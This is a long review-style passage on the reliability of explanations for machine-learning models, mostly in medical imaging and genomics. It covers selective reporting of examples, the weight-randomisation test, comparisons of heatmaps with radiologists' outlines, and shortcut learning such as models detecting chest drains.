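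A study that aims to explain errors needs more than a random sample. When a model is 95% accurate, a random sample of 20 cases has a 36% chance of containing no errors. Researchers can solve this by setting quotas, for instance ten false positives (healthy patients the model classifies as ill) and ten false negatives (ill patients it classifies as healthy), and drawing each group at random. Separate quotas help because false alarms and missed diseases can have different causes. Researchers must then report results for each group separately, because errors are far more common in the combined sample than in the model's normal output.

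### The comparison with clinical trials

Zhou and colleagues compare their proposals to clinical trials, whose authors must report adverse events as well as benefits. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* sets out a related rule for medical AI in CONSORT-AI, a checklist from 2020. Under this rule, authors should describe any analysis of the system's errors or explain why they did none. The stated reasons are that AI systems can make errors that are hard to foresee, and that doctors need to know for which patients a system is safe.

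*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, has a similar norm for examples. It calls for developers to print at least one test question with an answer. For full credit, they must also state whether the examples are representative of the whole test.

Authors often follow such rules only in part. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) found that 77% of 65 trials met the requirement on errors. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 27 of 74 reports, or 36.5%, fully met it. The two papers counted differently, so their figures do not show a decline. Martindale and colleagues counted trials to which the requirement did not apply as meeting it, while Ko and colleagues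 excluded such trials and counted only reports that met every part.

Journal requirements may help. Martindale and colleagues found that trials met a median of 92% of the whole checklist in journals that required an older, general version of it, compared with 82% in journals that required no guidelines. Stricter journals may also attract more careful authors, so the requirement may explain only part of the difference.

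The comparison with trials is imperfect. Doctors can usually observe whether a patient has died or had a stroke, but researchers often have no independent record of what information a model used, so they may disagree about whether an explanation failed. CONSORT-AI covers the system's errors but does not require authors to explain them with heatmaps or any other method. Trials also test a finished treatment, while many interpretability researchers are still looking for something to test, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its proposals. This is sensible as long as authors do not later present an exploratory result as evidence that a method is reliable.

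### The cost in labour and page space

Much of the extra work is computation. A program that makes three heatmaps can usually make thousands, and according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, several random baselines take no more computation than running the model once. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of circuits, also reports that checking how well the evidence holds up takes little computation compared with finding the circuit. Its authors fixed their plan before the main experiment by saving a timestamped copy in a public repository.

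*Reproducibility* (2025) reports that registering a study beforehand can lengthen projects and increase stress, although researchers who have considered the practice recommend it overall. Expert judgement also takes time, but a study needs little of it to estimate a success rate. If a radiologist rates 100 randomly drawn heatmaps, the estimate will usually be within about 10 percentage points of the true rate. At one minute per heatmap, this takes less than two hours.

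Page space is a weaker objection, because "12 of 100 randomly drawn heatmaps highlighted the diseased area" fits on one line and the heatmaps themselves can go in an appendix. Authors may worry more about how that sentence looks beside a rival paper with three perfect examples. *Rigor in AI* (2025) notes that negative results are less likely to reach publication. Requiring every paper to report such results would remove some of the disadvantage that authors face when they disclose them voluntarily.

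Explaining errors takes much more work than counting them. Someone has to work out whether the model used a shortcut, confused two similar diseases, or was right and the reference label was wrong, which may require a new experiment. For a circuit in a language model, explaining a single case can require a series of interventions. A reasonable compromise is to measure results over all test cases, examine a small random sample of errors in depth, and state how many of them remain unexplained.

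## The case for testing or simplifying models instead

Some critics think that explaining more failures would achieve little because explanations of both failures and successes are too unreliable. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, who write about AI in medicine, want hospitals to base their trust in a model on thorough testing. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants high-stakes decisions to be made with models simple enough for people to understand. She and nine others also argue that researchers should work out what explanations are for before inventing more methods.

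### Why a heatmap cannot vouch for one diagnosis

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) distinguishes between explaining how a model behaves in general and explaining a single decision. According to the summary in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), a reply by Cinà, Röber and colleagues, the argument is that explanations can help with the first, but a doctor who looks at the explanation for one patient often cannot tell whether it makes sense and falls back on intuition.

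Suppose a heatmap marks an area of an X-ray that contains both a cloudy patch and a wire from a heart monitor. The doctor notices the patch and assumes the model responded to it, but a model that responded to the wire could produce the same heatmap. A developer with 500 heatmaps can more easily tell which one the model responds to, because in some of them the wire will lie far from any disease. The doctor has only one heatmap, so the reason to trust the diagnosis has to come from validation, which means measuring the model's performance on patients it was not trained on, preferably including some from other hospitals.

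Others would rely on clinical trials. Cinà and colleagues cite the argument that doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, because trials have shown they work. *The AI/ML Wars* (2022) reports that Babic and colleagues also prefer well-designed trials to explanations in high-stakes medicine.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection to individual explanations mostly applies to images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. If an explanation of a prediction from health records picks out a patient's glucose level, a doctor can judge whether that is a sensible reason. This is true, but the doctor's judgment shows only that the explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful to how the model made the prediction.

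*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) makes a more practical reply. Post-hoc explanations are produced for an existing model by a separate procedure, and the paper concedes that they only approximate the model's reasoning. But it argues that they can still make doctors working with AI more accurate. Ghassemi remains wary. In August 2026 she commented on a study of skin diagnosis in HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, saying that both AI and explainability methods "can engage automation bias in humans", meaning that people defer too readily to the machine. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) goes further, calling for people to stop using misleading post-hoc explanations when attempts to explain a model have failed.

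### The wrong answer can have the same heatmap

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that explanations of a black box, a model too complicated or too secret for people to follow, must sometimes be wrong. If a simple explanation reproduced the model's behaviour perfectly, people could use it instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one decision in ten, and users don't know which one.

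This argument works best against methods like LIME, which fit a second model to imitate the first. It is weaker against an explanation that only claims to identify one important feature, because such an explanation can be incomplete and still true. Rudin also shows that even a good imitation can mislead. Some US courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to predict whether people will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. However, race correlates with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can imitate the scores even if COMPAS doesn't use race.

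Rudin's best-known example is a photograph of a Siberian husky. The heatmap of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the heatmap of evidence for "transverse flute". She attributes such similarities to the fact that heatmaps tend to highlight edges, which are in the same place whichever class the user asks about. The heatmap shows where the network found relevant information, but not how it used that information.

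A reader who sees only the husky heatmap will probably conclude that the network recognised the dog. Rudin therefore calls it misleading to demonstrate a method using only the correct class, since the heatmaps could be identical "even if the model is *always* wrong". Random sampling doesn't solve this problem, because an author could draw 100 photographs at random and still print only the heatmap for the correct class each time. Readers also need the heatmap for a wrong class, ideally the highest-scoring one.

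The husky example was itself selected, so it shows only that the problem can occur. Rudin expects the problem to be common but gives no figure for how often it occurs.

### Models that people can read

Rudin proposes using an interpretable model instead, with its form restricted so that people can follow how it makes predictions. The restrictions depend on the task. For example, a program called CORELS used data from Broward County, Florida, to produce a model with three rules for predicting arrests. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Broward County data, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

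CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + *λ* × number of rules

where *λ* is the price of an extra rule. If *λ* is 0.01, a fourth rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but mathematical shortcuts let the program rule out most of them, and it found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

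Short models also give clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently of one another, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake, compared with 3% for a form with three entries.

The dispute over selected examples hardly arises for such a model. Authors don't need to choose which predictions to explain, because readers can use the three rules to work out the reason for any prediction, right or wrong.

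Images are harder because a rule about individual pixels would mean nothing to a reader. Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a picture with prototypes, which are patches taken from training images. To identify a bird, such a network measures how closely parts such as the head and throat resemble the prototypes for each species, and adds up the weighted similarities. The network calculates its answer from these comparisons, so they can't contradict it.

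However, an ordinary neural network still computes the similarities. A reader can see that the network matched two patches, but not whether it matched them by colour, shape or background. Authors can also still choose which pictures to print, so the case for representative samples applies to readable image models too. Rudin's illustration, for example, shows a clay-coloured sparrow that the network identified correctly.

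### The price in accuracy

Rudin argues that readable models are often as accurate as black boxes, because many different models can predict about equally well on the same data. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. If readable models were much less accurate, though, patients might be better off with a black box.

In an August 2026 interview with AIhub, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin said that she and her collaborators had proved that simple models perform as well as complex ones under very general conditions when the data are noisy. For example, two people with identical records may behave differently after leaving prison, and no model can get both right from the records alone. A more complex model would mostly be fitting random variation. This reasoning is persuasive for arrests and loans,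 but less so for recognising a pacemaker, where the answer is visible in the image and Howard and colleagues' network was nearly always right.

The evidence is mixed on whether simpler models can match black boxes. Rudin's group matched the accuracy of black boxes in a credit-scoring competition, according to INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report of one of her lectures. Her group also found that a black box for predicting breast cancer relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts. A much simpler model they built around this asymmetry performed "nearly as well".

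*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found that a readable model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, performed slightly worse than a black box. The readable model reached an AUC of 0.900 and the black box 0.917, so the black box correctly ranked about 17 more of every 1,000 pairs of positive and negative cases. A predictor built from SHAP explanations of the black box reached 0.895, which the paper presents as evidence that people can keep the accurate model and lose little by explaining it afterwards. But like ProPublica's imitation of COMPAS, this predictor could match the original model's scores without using the same features.

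Other researchers doubt that readable models can replace black boxes everywhere. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes that matching a black box's accuracy with a readable model takes a lot of subject expertise. In *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) write that readable models often cannot represent the complexity of medical images.

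Rudin has proposed a rule that would allow for such cases by banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions only where an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models were on the same task. The weaker rule seems hard to object to, since it would produce the evidence needed to settle the argument in each case.

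She also accepts black boxes where mistakes matter little or where people can correct the output, for example when a program outlines organs in a scan. She told AIhub that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable". Her preferred solution does not yet exist for these models, so researchers still have to test them or explain them afterwards.

### Deciding what an explanation is for

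In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers invented methods before agreeing on what counts as an explanation or what it should help people do, so they cannot compare their results or build on them.

The researchers had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. It classified 77% of the papers as proposing a new method, but only 11% as formally defining what the explanation should achieve and 11% as including a user study. The researchers checked 25 of its answers and agreed with 88%, so these figures are approximate. They also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, although 26 had found the methods at least moderately helpful.

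They propose that researchers start with the purpose of an explanation, such as finding bugs or helping a doctor decide. Researchers should then specify what properties the explanation needs for that purpose, test whether it has them, and work out what users can do with the result. Faithfulness is usually necessary but rarely sufficient. For example, a bank might truthfully tell a man that it would have given him a loan if he were younger, but he can't change his age. A heatmap might correctly mark a breast lesion that the radiologist had already found.

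Under this approach, if an explanation method is meant to help developers find bugs, a paper would naturally test whether developers who use it find more bugs than those who don't. Examples of successes and failures can't answer that question. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025), a paper on medical imaging, likewise argues that researchers should agree on what an explanation is before they test any. In one of its proposed tests, a second model follows the explanation to score patches of an image, and researchers compare those scores with the original model's output.

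One objection is that deep learning advanced by trial and error long before anyone had a good theory of it. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could measure whether predictions were improving, whereas explanation research has no comparable measure of progress. They exempt work that aims only to understand how networks function, so their criticism does not cover studies like the rabbit couplet one.

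### What an outcome test can miss

A test can only reveal failures that occur in its data. If a model fails on one patient in 1,000, a random test set of 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of containing no such patient. A larger test helps with rare failures, but not with failures that never occur at the hospital that supplied the data. Borra and colleagues report a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. When researchers tested models on scans from a different manufacturer or protocol than the one used in training, the AUC fell by 0.05 on average. A test at a hospital with one type of scanner could not have detected this drop.

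Overall accuracy can also hide failures. Suppose a model is right for only 60% of a subgroup that makes up 2% of the test set, but for 95% of the other patients. Its overall accuracy is 94.3%, and with 1,000 patients, the 0.7-point drop from 95% could easily be chance. If someone thinks to examine the subgroup separately, the problem will be obvious, because the model will be right for about 12 of the 20 patients instead of the expected 19.

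It is hard to know where to look for failures, because medical test sets can contain subgroups that nobody has labelled. Even with good records, checking every subgroup would produce many false alarms. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics, taken two at a time, define 760 subgroups. If the model worked equally well in all of them, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would still flag about 38. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that current analyses are often designed for one type of failure at a time, such as spurious correlations or errors in rare subgroups.

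Supporters of testing can answer that these are reasons to test more widely and to keep monitoring a model after a hospital adopts it, and that a trial measures whether patients benefit, which no explanation can show. Cinà and colleagues accept this but see no need to choose between trials and explanations. They add that trials are slow and expensive, may not reflect ordinary practice, and can quickly become outdated, so it helps if an explanation exposes an implausible model before a trial begins. This only helps if the explanation is faithful, since an unfaithful one could lead researchers to abandon a good model.

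The comparison with drugs also has a weakness, because a hospital's new scanner may change the images a model receives but won't change a drug's chemistry. Cinà and colleagues suggest that AI needs closer oversight than other treatments partly because it can become unreliable when its input data change.

### Readable models can use shortcuts too

A simple model trained on data with a spurious feature can use that feature as easily as a complicated model can. Rudin replies that people would notice. In her example, Zech and colleagues' network picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which described the equipment, and she argues that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have revealed the problem. She thus concedes that explanation methods would reveal at least some shortcuts.

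Suppose a readable model adds two points to a patient's pneumonia score if the X-ray came from a portable machine. Anyone can see the rule but must still decide whether it is acceptable. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so a doctor might find the rule reasonable, even though the type of machine is not evidence about the lungs and the rule could fail at a hospital that uses the machines differently. Rudin's experience with New York's power grid supports her view that readers who know the subject can catch such problems. Engineers could not make sense of a black box's repair recommendations, but they found mistakes in the simple models and the data. After these were corrected, the simple models became more accurate than the black boxes.

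*Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (2026) combines readable rules with automatic checks. Developers write a model's decision rules in a special programming language, and a program tests whether the rules meet explicit conditions. The program could reject every rule that mentions the X-ray machine if someone had thought to include that condition.

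## Do published examples show how explanations usually behave?

Selected examples would do little harm if they resembled the explanations a method usually produces. To check this, researchers have counted what papers report and run explanation methods on hundreds or thousands of cases. Most of this work involves DNA models or medical images.

### How often papers show only successes

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in three evaluated its method only by showing individual examples that looked convincing. One in five included a user study. Nauta and colleagues read only the main text of each paper, so they may have missed tests in the appendices.

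Researchers now have many numerical measures of explanation quality to use instead of anecdotes. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications with such measures and sorted the measures into 41 groups. They write that many studies still rely on a few examples, but they did not count those studies.

In a more recent survey of 3,575 genomics papers from 2010 to 2025, Zhou and colleagues found that 86% used only one explanation method. Nearly half relied on someone judging by eye whether the explanation made sense. Only 2.81%, or about 100 papers, tested an explanation in the laboratory. The survey covers any paper whose abstract mentions a term such as "attention mechanism" alongside genomics and machine learning, so it includes papers in which explanation was a minor part.

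Zhou and colleagues extracted these data with a language model, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They gave it ten worked examples and then had it check its answers against the text of each paper. One author also checked 100 randomly chosen papers by hand and agreed with 98% of the model's answers overall and 99% of its answers on whether a paper reported a failure. The 99% is less reassuring if few papers reported failures, because a program that always answered "no" would also be right about most papers.

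Zhou and colleagues plot the share of papers that reported failures but don't give the number. They write that authors typically did not disclose whether any explanations had failed to match expectations. They do not count an unexpected explanation as a reported failure if the authors present it as a possible discovery. This rule is sensible because otherwise authors could count every match with known biology as a success and every mismatch as a discovery, and the method could never fail.

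Medical imaging papers differ in whether they include explanations for wrong predictions. In *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 paper on a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps, and 95% of them at least partly matched the expected area of disease. All 100 came from correct predictions, so the review doesn't show how heatmaps look when the classifier is wrong. *Development and validation of a deep learning model for detecting signs*, a 2024 paper on tuberculosis screening, includes heatmaps for five X-rays that the model correctly classified as abnormal and five that it wrongly classified as abnormal.

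In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) chose their main example by a rule. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest and took the median for all correct detections. Among the correct detections that a radiologist had also marked, they printed the one closest to that median, so readers see an ordinary correct case instead of the best one.

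### An audit of explanations for DNA models

Zhou and colleagues also tested how well explanations usually work. They used three models that predict whether a transcription factor, a protein that helps switch genes on or off, will bind to a stretch of DNA. Laboratory experiments have located many binding sites, so the researchers could check whether explanations highlighted them. They tested five explanation methods, including LIME, on more than 88,000 DNA sequences with known sites.

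For a ten-letter site, for example, a program found the ten-letter stretch with the highest total importance and calculated how much of it overlapped the real site. A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. The table gives the results for one of the models, Nucleotide Transformer v3.

| Protein | Why Zhou and colleagues chose it | Overlap with the known site |
|---|---|---|
| **CTCF** | Long, clear binding site (easy) | Median above 0.5 for every method |
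| **MAX** | Long, clear binding site (easy) | Medians mostly 0.2 to 0.4 |
| **GATA1** | Short site of about six letters, often imperfect | Medians mostly 0.2 to 0.4, and near 0 for one method |
| **SP1** | Binds in DNA rich in G and C | Close to 0 for most sequences |
| **TBP** | Binds in DNA rich in A and T | Close to 0 for most sequences |

Zhou and colleagues included MAX as a case where any valid method must succeed, so even experts could not reliably predict where the explanations would work. A paper about CTCF could honestly print several good examples, but readers would be wrong to expect similar results for SP1. Even a paper about SP1 could fill a figure with good examples, since 1% of the 1,808 SP1 sequences with known sites is about 18 sequences.

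The five methods also disagreed. Zhou and colleagues used each method to rank all positions in each sequence by importance, then compared the rankings. Even the two most similar methods had an average correlation of only 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, since most positions in a sequence don't matter and their order may be mostly noise.

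Comparing each method's 20 most important positions avoids this problem. The closest pair of methods shared about 13 of 20 positions. Their score was 0.494, which is the number of positions on both lists divided by the number on at least one (13 shared positions out of 27 different ones would give 0.48). Zhou and colleagues describe this score as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions, which understates the overlap. Other pairs shared fewer positions, and readers of a paper that uses only one method cannot see this disagreement.

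In the deletion test, the researchers masked the highlighted positions one after another. For SP1 and TBP, the model stayed confident that the protein would bind, whichever method had chosen the positions. Zhou and colleagues conclude that no method reliably identified what the model was using. But if the model was using GC content or a similar shortcut, no short list of positions could have explained its predictions.

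### Heatmaps compared with radiologists' markings

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2021), Saporta, Gui and colleagues had two radiologists outline ten kinds of findings on chest X-rays, from fluid around the lungs to medical devices. Other radiologists outlined the same findings, which showed how closely experts agree. Saporta and colleagues compared heatmaps from seven methods with the first set of outlines. They measured overlap as the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, and counted a hit if the heatmap's brightest point fell inside the radiologists' outline.

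Grad-CAM did best overall, but its overlap was on average 26.6% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The difference in overlap varied widely by finding. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions but 56.1% higher for consolidation. It did worse on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, perhaps because its heatmaps show little fine detail.

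Grad-CAM's overlap also tended to be better when the model was more confident. An author who illustrates a paper with confident diagnoses of large, simple findings will therefore tend to show better heatmaps than usual, even if they chose the examples without looking at the heatmaps.

Saporta and colleagues made their main comparison only on X-rays where the model had correctly detected the finding, so that wrong predictions would not count against the heatmaps. The heatmaps were still often badly placed. The model detected medical devices very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the heatmap's brightest point fell on the device only 35.7% of the time.

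Chapagai and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2026, using 520 findings from the same collection of X-rays. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5% for a convolutional network (the traditional design for image models) and 38.1% for a vision transformer (a newer design). Radiologists scored 88.8%.

They also measured the hit rate for detected findings alone. In a larger set of 827 findings, the convolutional network's hit rate was 54.1% overall but 68.7% for the findings it had detected. Showing only correct predictions would therefore make Grad-CAM look better than it usually is. For the transformer, the hit rate fell from 36.8% overall to 15.1% for detected findings, so selecting correct predictions does not always make the heatmaps look better.

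The choice of disease can matter even more. The convolutional network's hit rate was 96.4% for enlarged hearts at the hospital that supplied its training data, but 5.3% for thickening of the lining around the lungs at two hospitals in Hanoi. An enlarged heart is a large target in a predictable place, so a good heatmap of one is weak evidence of how well the method works on other findings.

Radiologists' markings are also an imperfect standard. In *CheXthought* (2026), a dataset of expert readings of chest X-rays, the regions marked by two experts overlapped by an average of 0.60. A heatmap that overlaps with one expert's marking by 0.60 may therefore be as good as another expert's marking.

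Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025), in *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, tested Grad-CAM on three-dimensional scans, which are stacks of images called slices. A radiologist rated 50 randomly chosen heatmaps each from breast MRI, chest CT and knee MRI scans, without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 of the 150 Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted a slice containing the lesion (23 breast, 14 lung and no knee heatmaps). None of the 150 accurately pointed to the lesion's core.

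The knee model had an AUC of only 0.69, so its heatmaps may have reflected a real failure to find the torn cartilage. But the breast and lung models had AUCs of 0.91 and 0.92. The lung result is especially bad because the researchers had cropped each scan to put the nodule in the centre, so a fixed mark in the middle of every scan would nearly always have hit the core.

Some caution is still needed, because only one radiologist rated the heatmaps and Grad-CAM was the baseline for a method that Müller-Franzes and colleagues had developed. Researchers have little incentive to get the best results out of a method they want to outperform. The new method, which used a different model, highlighted the right slice in 136 of 150 cases and the core in 57.

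Grad-CAM did much better in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), where its heatmaps for 912 CT images had an average overlap of 0.72 with radiologists' outlines and a hit rate of 91%. Since results vary this much between studies, authors cannot assume that a method that worked on someone else's model will work on their own.

### The weight-randomisation test

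A heatmap can also match a radiologist's outline for reasons that have little to do with the model. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight heatmap methods on X-rays of patients with pneumonia or pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). As a baseline, they averaged the radiologists' markings from other patients into a single mask, which shows where the disease usually appears but is the same for every patient.

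For pneumothorax, this mask matched the radiologists' outlines significantly better than four of the eight methods did, and about as well as three others. For pneumonia, it beat seven of the eight. Only XRAI, a method that highlights whole regions of an image, beat it on both diseases. Networks trained to locate the disease did better still, so the X-rays contained enough information to find it.

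Arun and colleagues also used the weight-randomisation test, which checks whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned. A network's weights are the numbers it learns during training. The test has four steps:

1. Make a heatmap for an X-ray using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the network's last layer with random numbers and make the heatmap again.
3. Do the same for the layer before it, and continue until every layer is random.
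4. Compare the final heatmap with the original.

Fully randomising a network erases what it learned about pneumonia, so its heatmap should then look very different from the original. To set a threshold, Arun and colleagues measured the average similarity between the trained network's heatmaps for two different X-rays, using 50 random pairs. A method passed if its heatmaps from before and after full randomisation were less similar than this average.

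Five of the eight methods failed this test on pneumothorax and two failed on pneumonia. XRAI matched radiologists' outlines best but failed on both conditions. Grad-CAM passed on both, although it matched the outlines no better than the average mask did. A researcher who chose the method with the most plausible heatmaps would therefore have picked one whose heatmaps depended too little on the trained network.

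A heatmap can depend on the network's weights, and so pass the test, but still misdescribe how the network uses the image. Chapagai and colleagues found that Grad-CAM passed a version of the test with both of their models, yet its brightest points often missed the disease. For the convolutional network, LIME also agreed only weakly with Grad-CAM and SHAP about how strongly the evidence was concentrated on the chest.

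In their other two tests, Arun and colleagues compared heatmaps from separately trained networks, and most methods gave quite different heatmaps. This result is harder to interpret, because two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence, in which case faithful heatmaps should differ. Each of the eight methods failed at least one of the four tests, but the weight-randomisation failures are the most worrying.

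### The model or the explanation may be at fault

As with the SP1 explanations, a heatmap that misses the disease can mean that the model used the wrong evidence, that the heatmap was unfaithful, or both. Saporta and colleagues point out that a poor match with radiologists' outlines does not show which of these happened.

Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. A model could learn to recognise the tube instead of the trapped air. Much of the tube lies outside the area that radiologists outline, so a faithful heatmap would highlight it and get a low score. This heatmap would be more useful than one that matched the outline, because it would show doctors that the model might miss untreated patients.

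The comparisons with experts therefore measure how plausible explanations usually are, and are much weaker evidence of how faithful they are. They still show that a paper with only plausible examples can hide how often the model uses the wrong evidence or how often the method fails.

It is unclear how far these results apply to other fields. Nauta and colleagues covered computer science conferences up to 2020, and Zhou and colleagues covered genomics. The systematic checks involved a few image and DNA models, and none tested explanations of language models.

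### Whether readers can detect selection

Readers usually see only the examples that authors choose to print. Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor with much more information than a reader could detect that explanations had been selected. In a scenario much like their loan example, a company generates ten possible explanations for each person and secretly avoids any that involve changing the person's sex, marital status or family relationship.

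If the company says it always reports the explanation with the smallest overall change, an auditor who recreates all ten explanations can detect that this is false, because some of the reported explanations are not the smallest. Detection is harder if the company instead claims to report the explanation that changes the fewest features. Several explanations often tie under this rule, so the company can usually follow it and still choose one that avoids the sensitive features. In a test on real data, the auditor found nothing suspicious in the first 10 cases, but 8 of the first 100 broke the stated rule. An auditor who checked 10 of those 100 at random would have a 42% chance of missing all 8.

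Detection is even harder if the auditor doesn't know the random numbers that the program used to generate its explanations. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, in which one run could change any feature and the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, so its manipulated explanations scored better on this common measure of quality than the unrestricted ones. The researchers also proved that an auditor who knows nothing about which models, methods and ranking rules were possible cannot detect selection.

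Publishing the code lets an auditor rerun it and check whether the stated procedure can produce the published explanation. But the auditor still can't tell how many other explanations the authors produced and left out.

Heatmaps leave less room for this kind of manipulation, because Grad-CAM always produces the same heatmap for a given network, layer, class and image. Authors can still choose all four, as well as the explanation method. But if they release the model and the test images, readers can make heatmaps for a random sample of images instead of having to work out how the authors chose their examples.

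## Do shortcuts show up in a model's errors? Evidence from medical imaging

A model meant to detect collapsed lungs can instead learn to detect chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat them. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 chest X-rays show a collapsed lung, and that 80 of those 100 also show a drain. Of the other 900 X-rays, 20 show a drain inserted for another reason. A model that detects only drains labels 80 + 880 = 960 images correctly, so it is 96% accurate.

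The model's 40 errors are exactly the cases where a patient has a collapsed lung or a drain but not both. It misses all 20 patients with an untreated collapsed lung, who most need a diagnosis, and raises a false alarm for the 20 patients who have a drain but no collapsed lung. A radiologist who looked through these 40 images would probably notice the pattern without a heatmap. In the 80 cases that the model detected correctly, the radiologist would always see a drain, but might not find that suspicious because patients with a collapsed lung often have one.

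Now suppose that all 100 patients with a collapsed lung have a drain and nobody else does. The same model makes no errors, so error analysis can't reveal that it relies on the drain. It would still miss every patient who arrived at an emergency department with an untreated collapsed lung.

### Chest drains and untreated patients

The drain problem did show up in a real model's errors. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a radiologist's review of the false positives and false negatives of a chest X-ray classifier on NIH images. Many of the collapsed lungs the model missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains and found one in 80% of the collapsed-lung cases. The model's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

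They call the presence of such unlabelled subgroups "hidden stratification". Here the hidden subgroup mattered more than the rest, because a collapsed lung can kill if untreated but is usually much less dangerous once treated.

The gap does not prove that the model used the drain, because doctors may be more likely to insert drains when a lung has collapsed badly, and a bad collapse may be easier to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also found subgroups on which models performed poorly even though no shortcut was apparent. A hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, probably because subtle fractures are hard to see. Researchers can therefore use a pattern in the errors to decide where to look, but they need another test to find the cause.

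Someone also has to notice the pattern. To make this easier, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had a program sort the collapsed-lung images into clusters according to the network's internal responses, and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster. The program needed no drain labels, although a person would still have had to examine the clusters to spot the difference. The method did not work on a collection of bone X-rays. Metal hardware such as screws was about equally common in both clusters (29% and 26%), even though the model performed much better on images with hardware than on others.

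*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) repeated the drain comparison with a different collection of X-rays, CheXpert. Each test used 300 images with a collapsed lung and the same 300 images without a collapsed lung or a drain. The models' AUC was 0.85 when all the patients with a collapsed lung had drains, 0.77 when none did, and 0.81 when half did.

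The last figure is the average of the other two because half of the ill patients come from each group. If 80% of the patients had drains, as in the NIH data, the same model would score about 0.83. A developer could therefore raise the score without improving the model by testing it on more patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated.

### Clues in correct predictions

A shortcut can also show up when the model is right. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) trained ten published model designs on 20,515 X-ray examinations from British hospitals. They then made heatmaps for the best model, using only X-rays it had correctly classified as COVID-19. Some heatmaps highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations on the images.

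This is good evidence against the view that only errors can raise suspicion of a shortcut, but it depended on the choice of heatmap. Harkness and colleagues used two methods on correct predictions. The Grad-CAM maps mostly highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, which looked medically reasonable, so these maps alone would have been reassuring. The tubes and annotations appeared in maps from a gradient method that shows finer detail.

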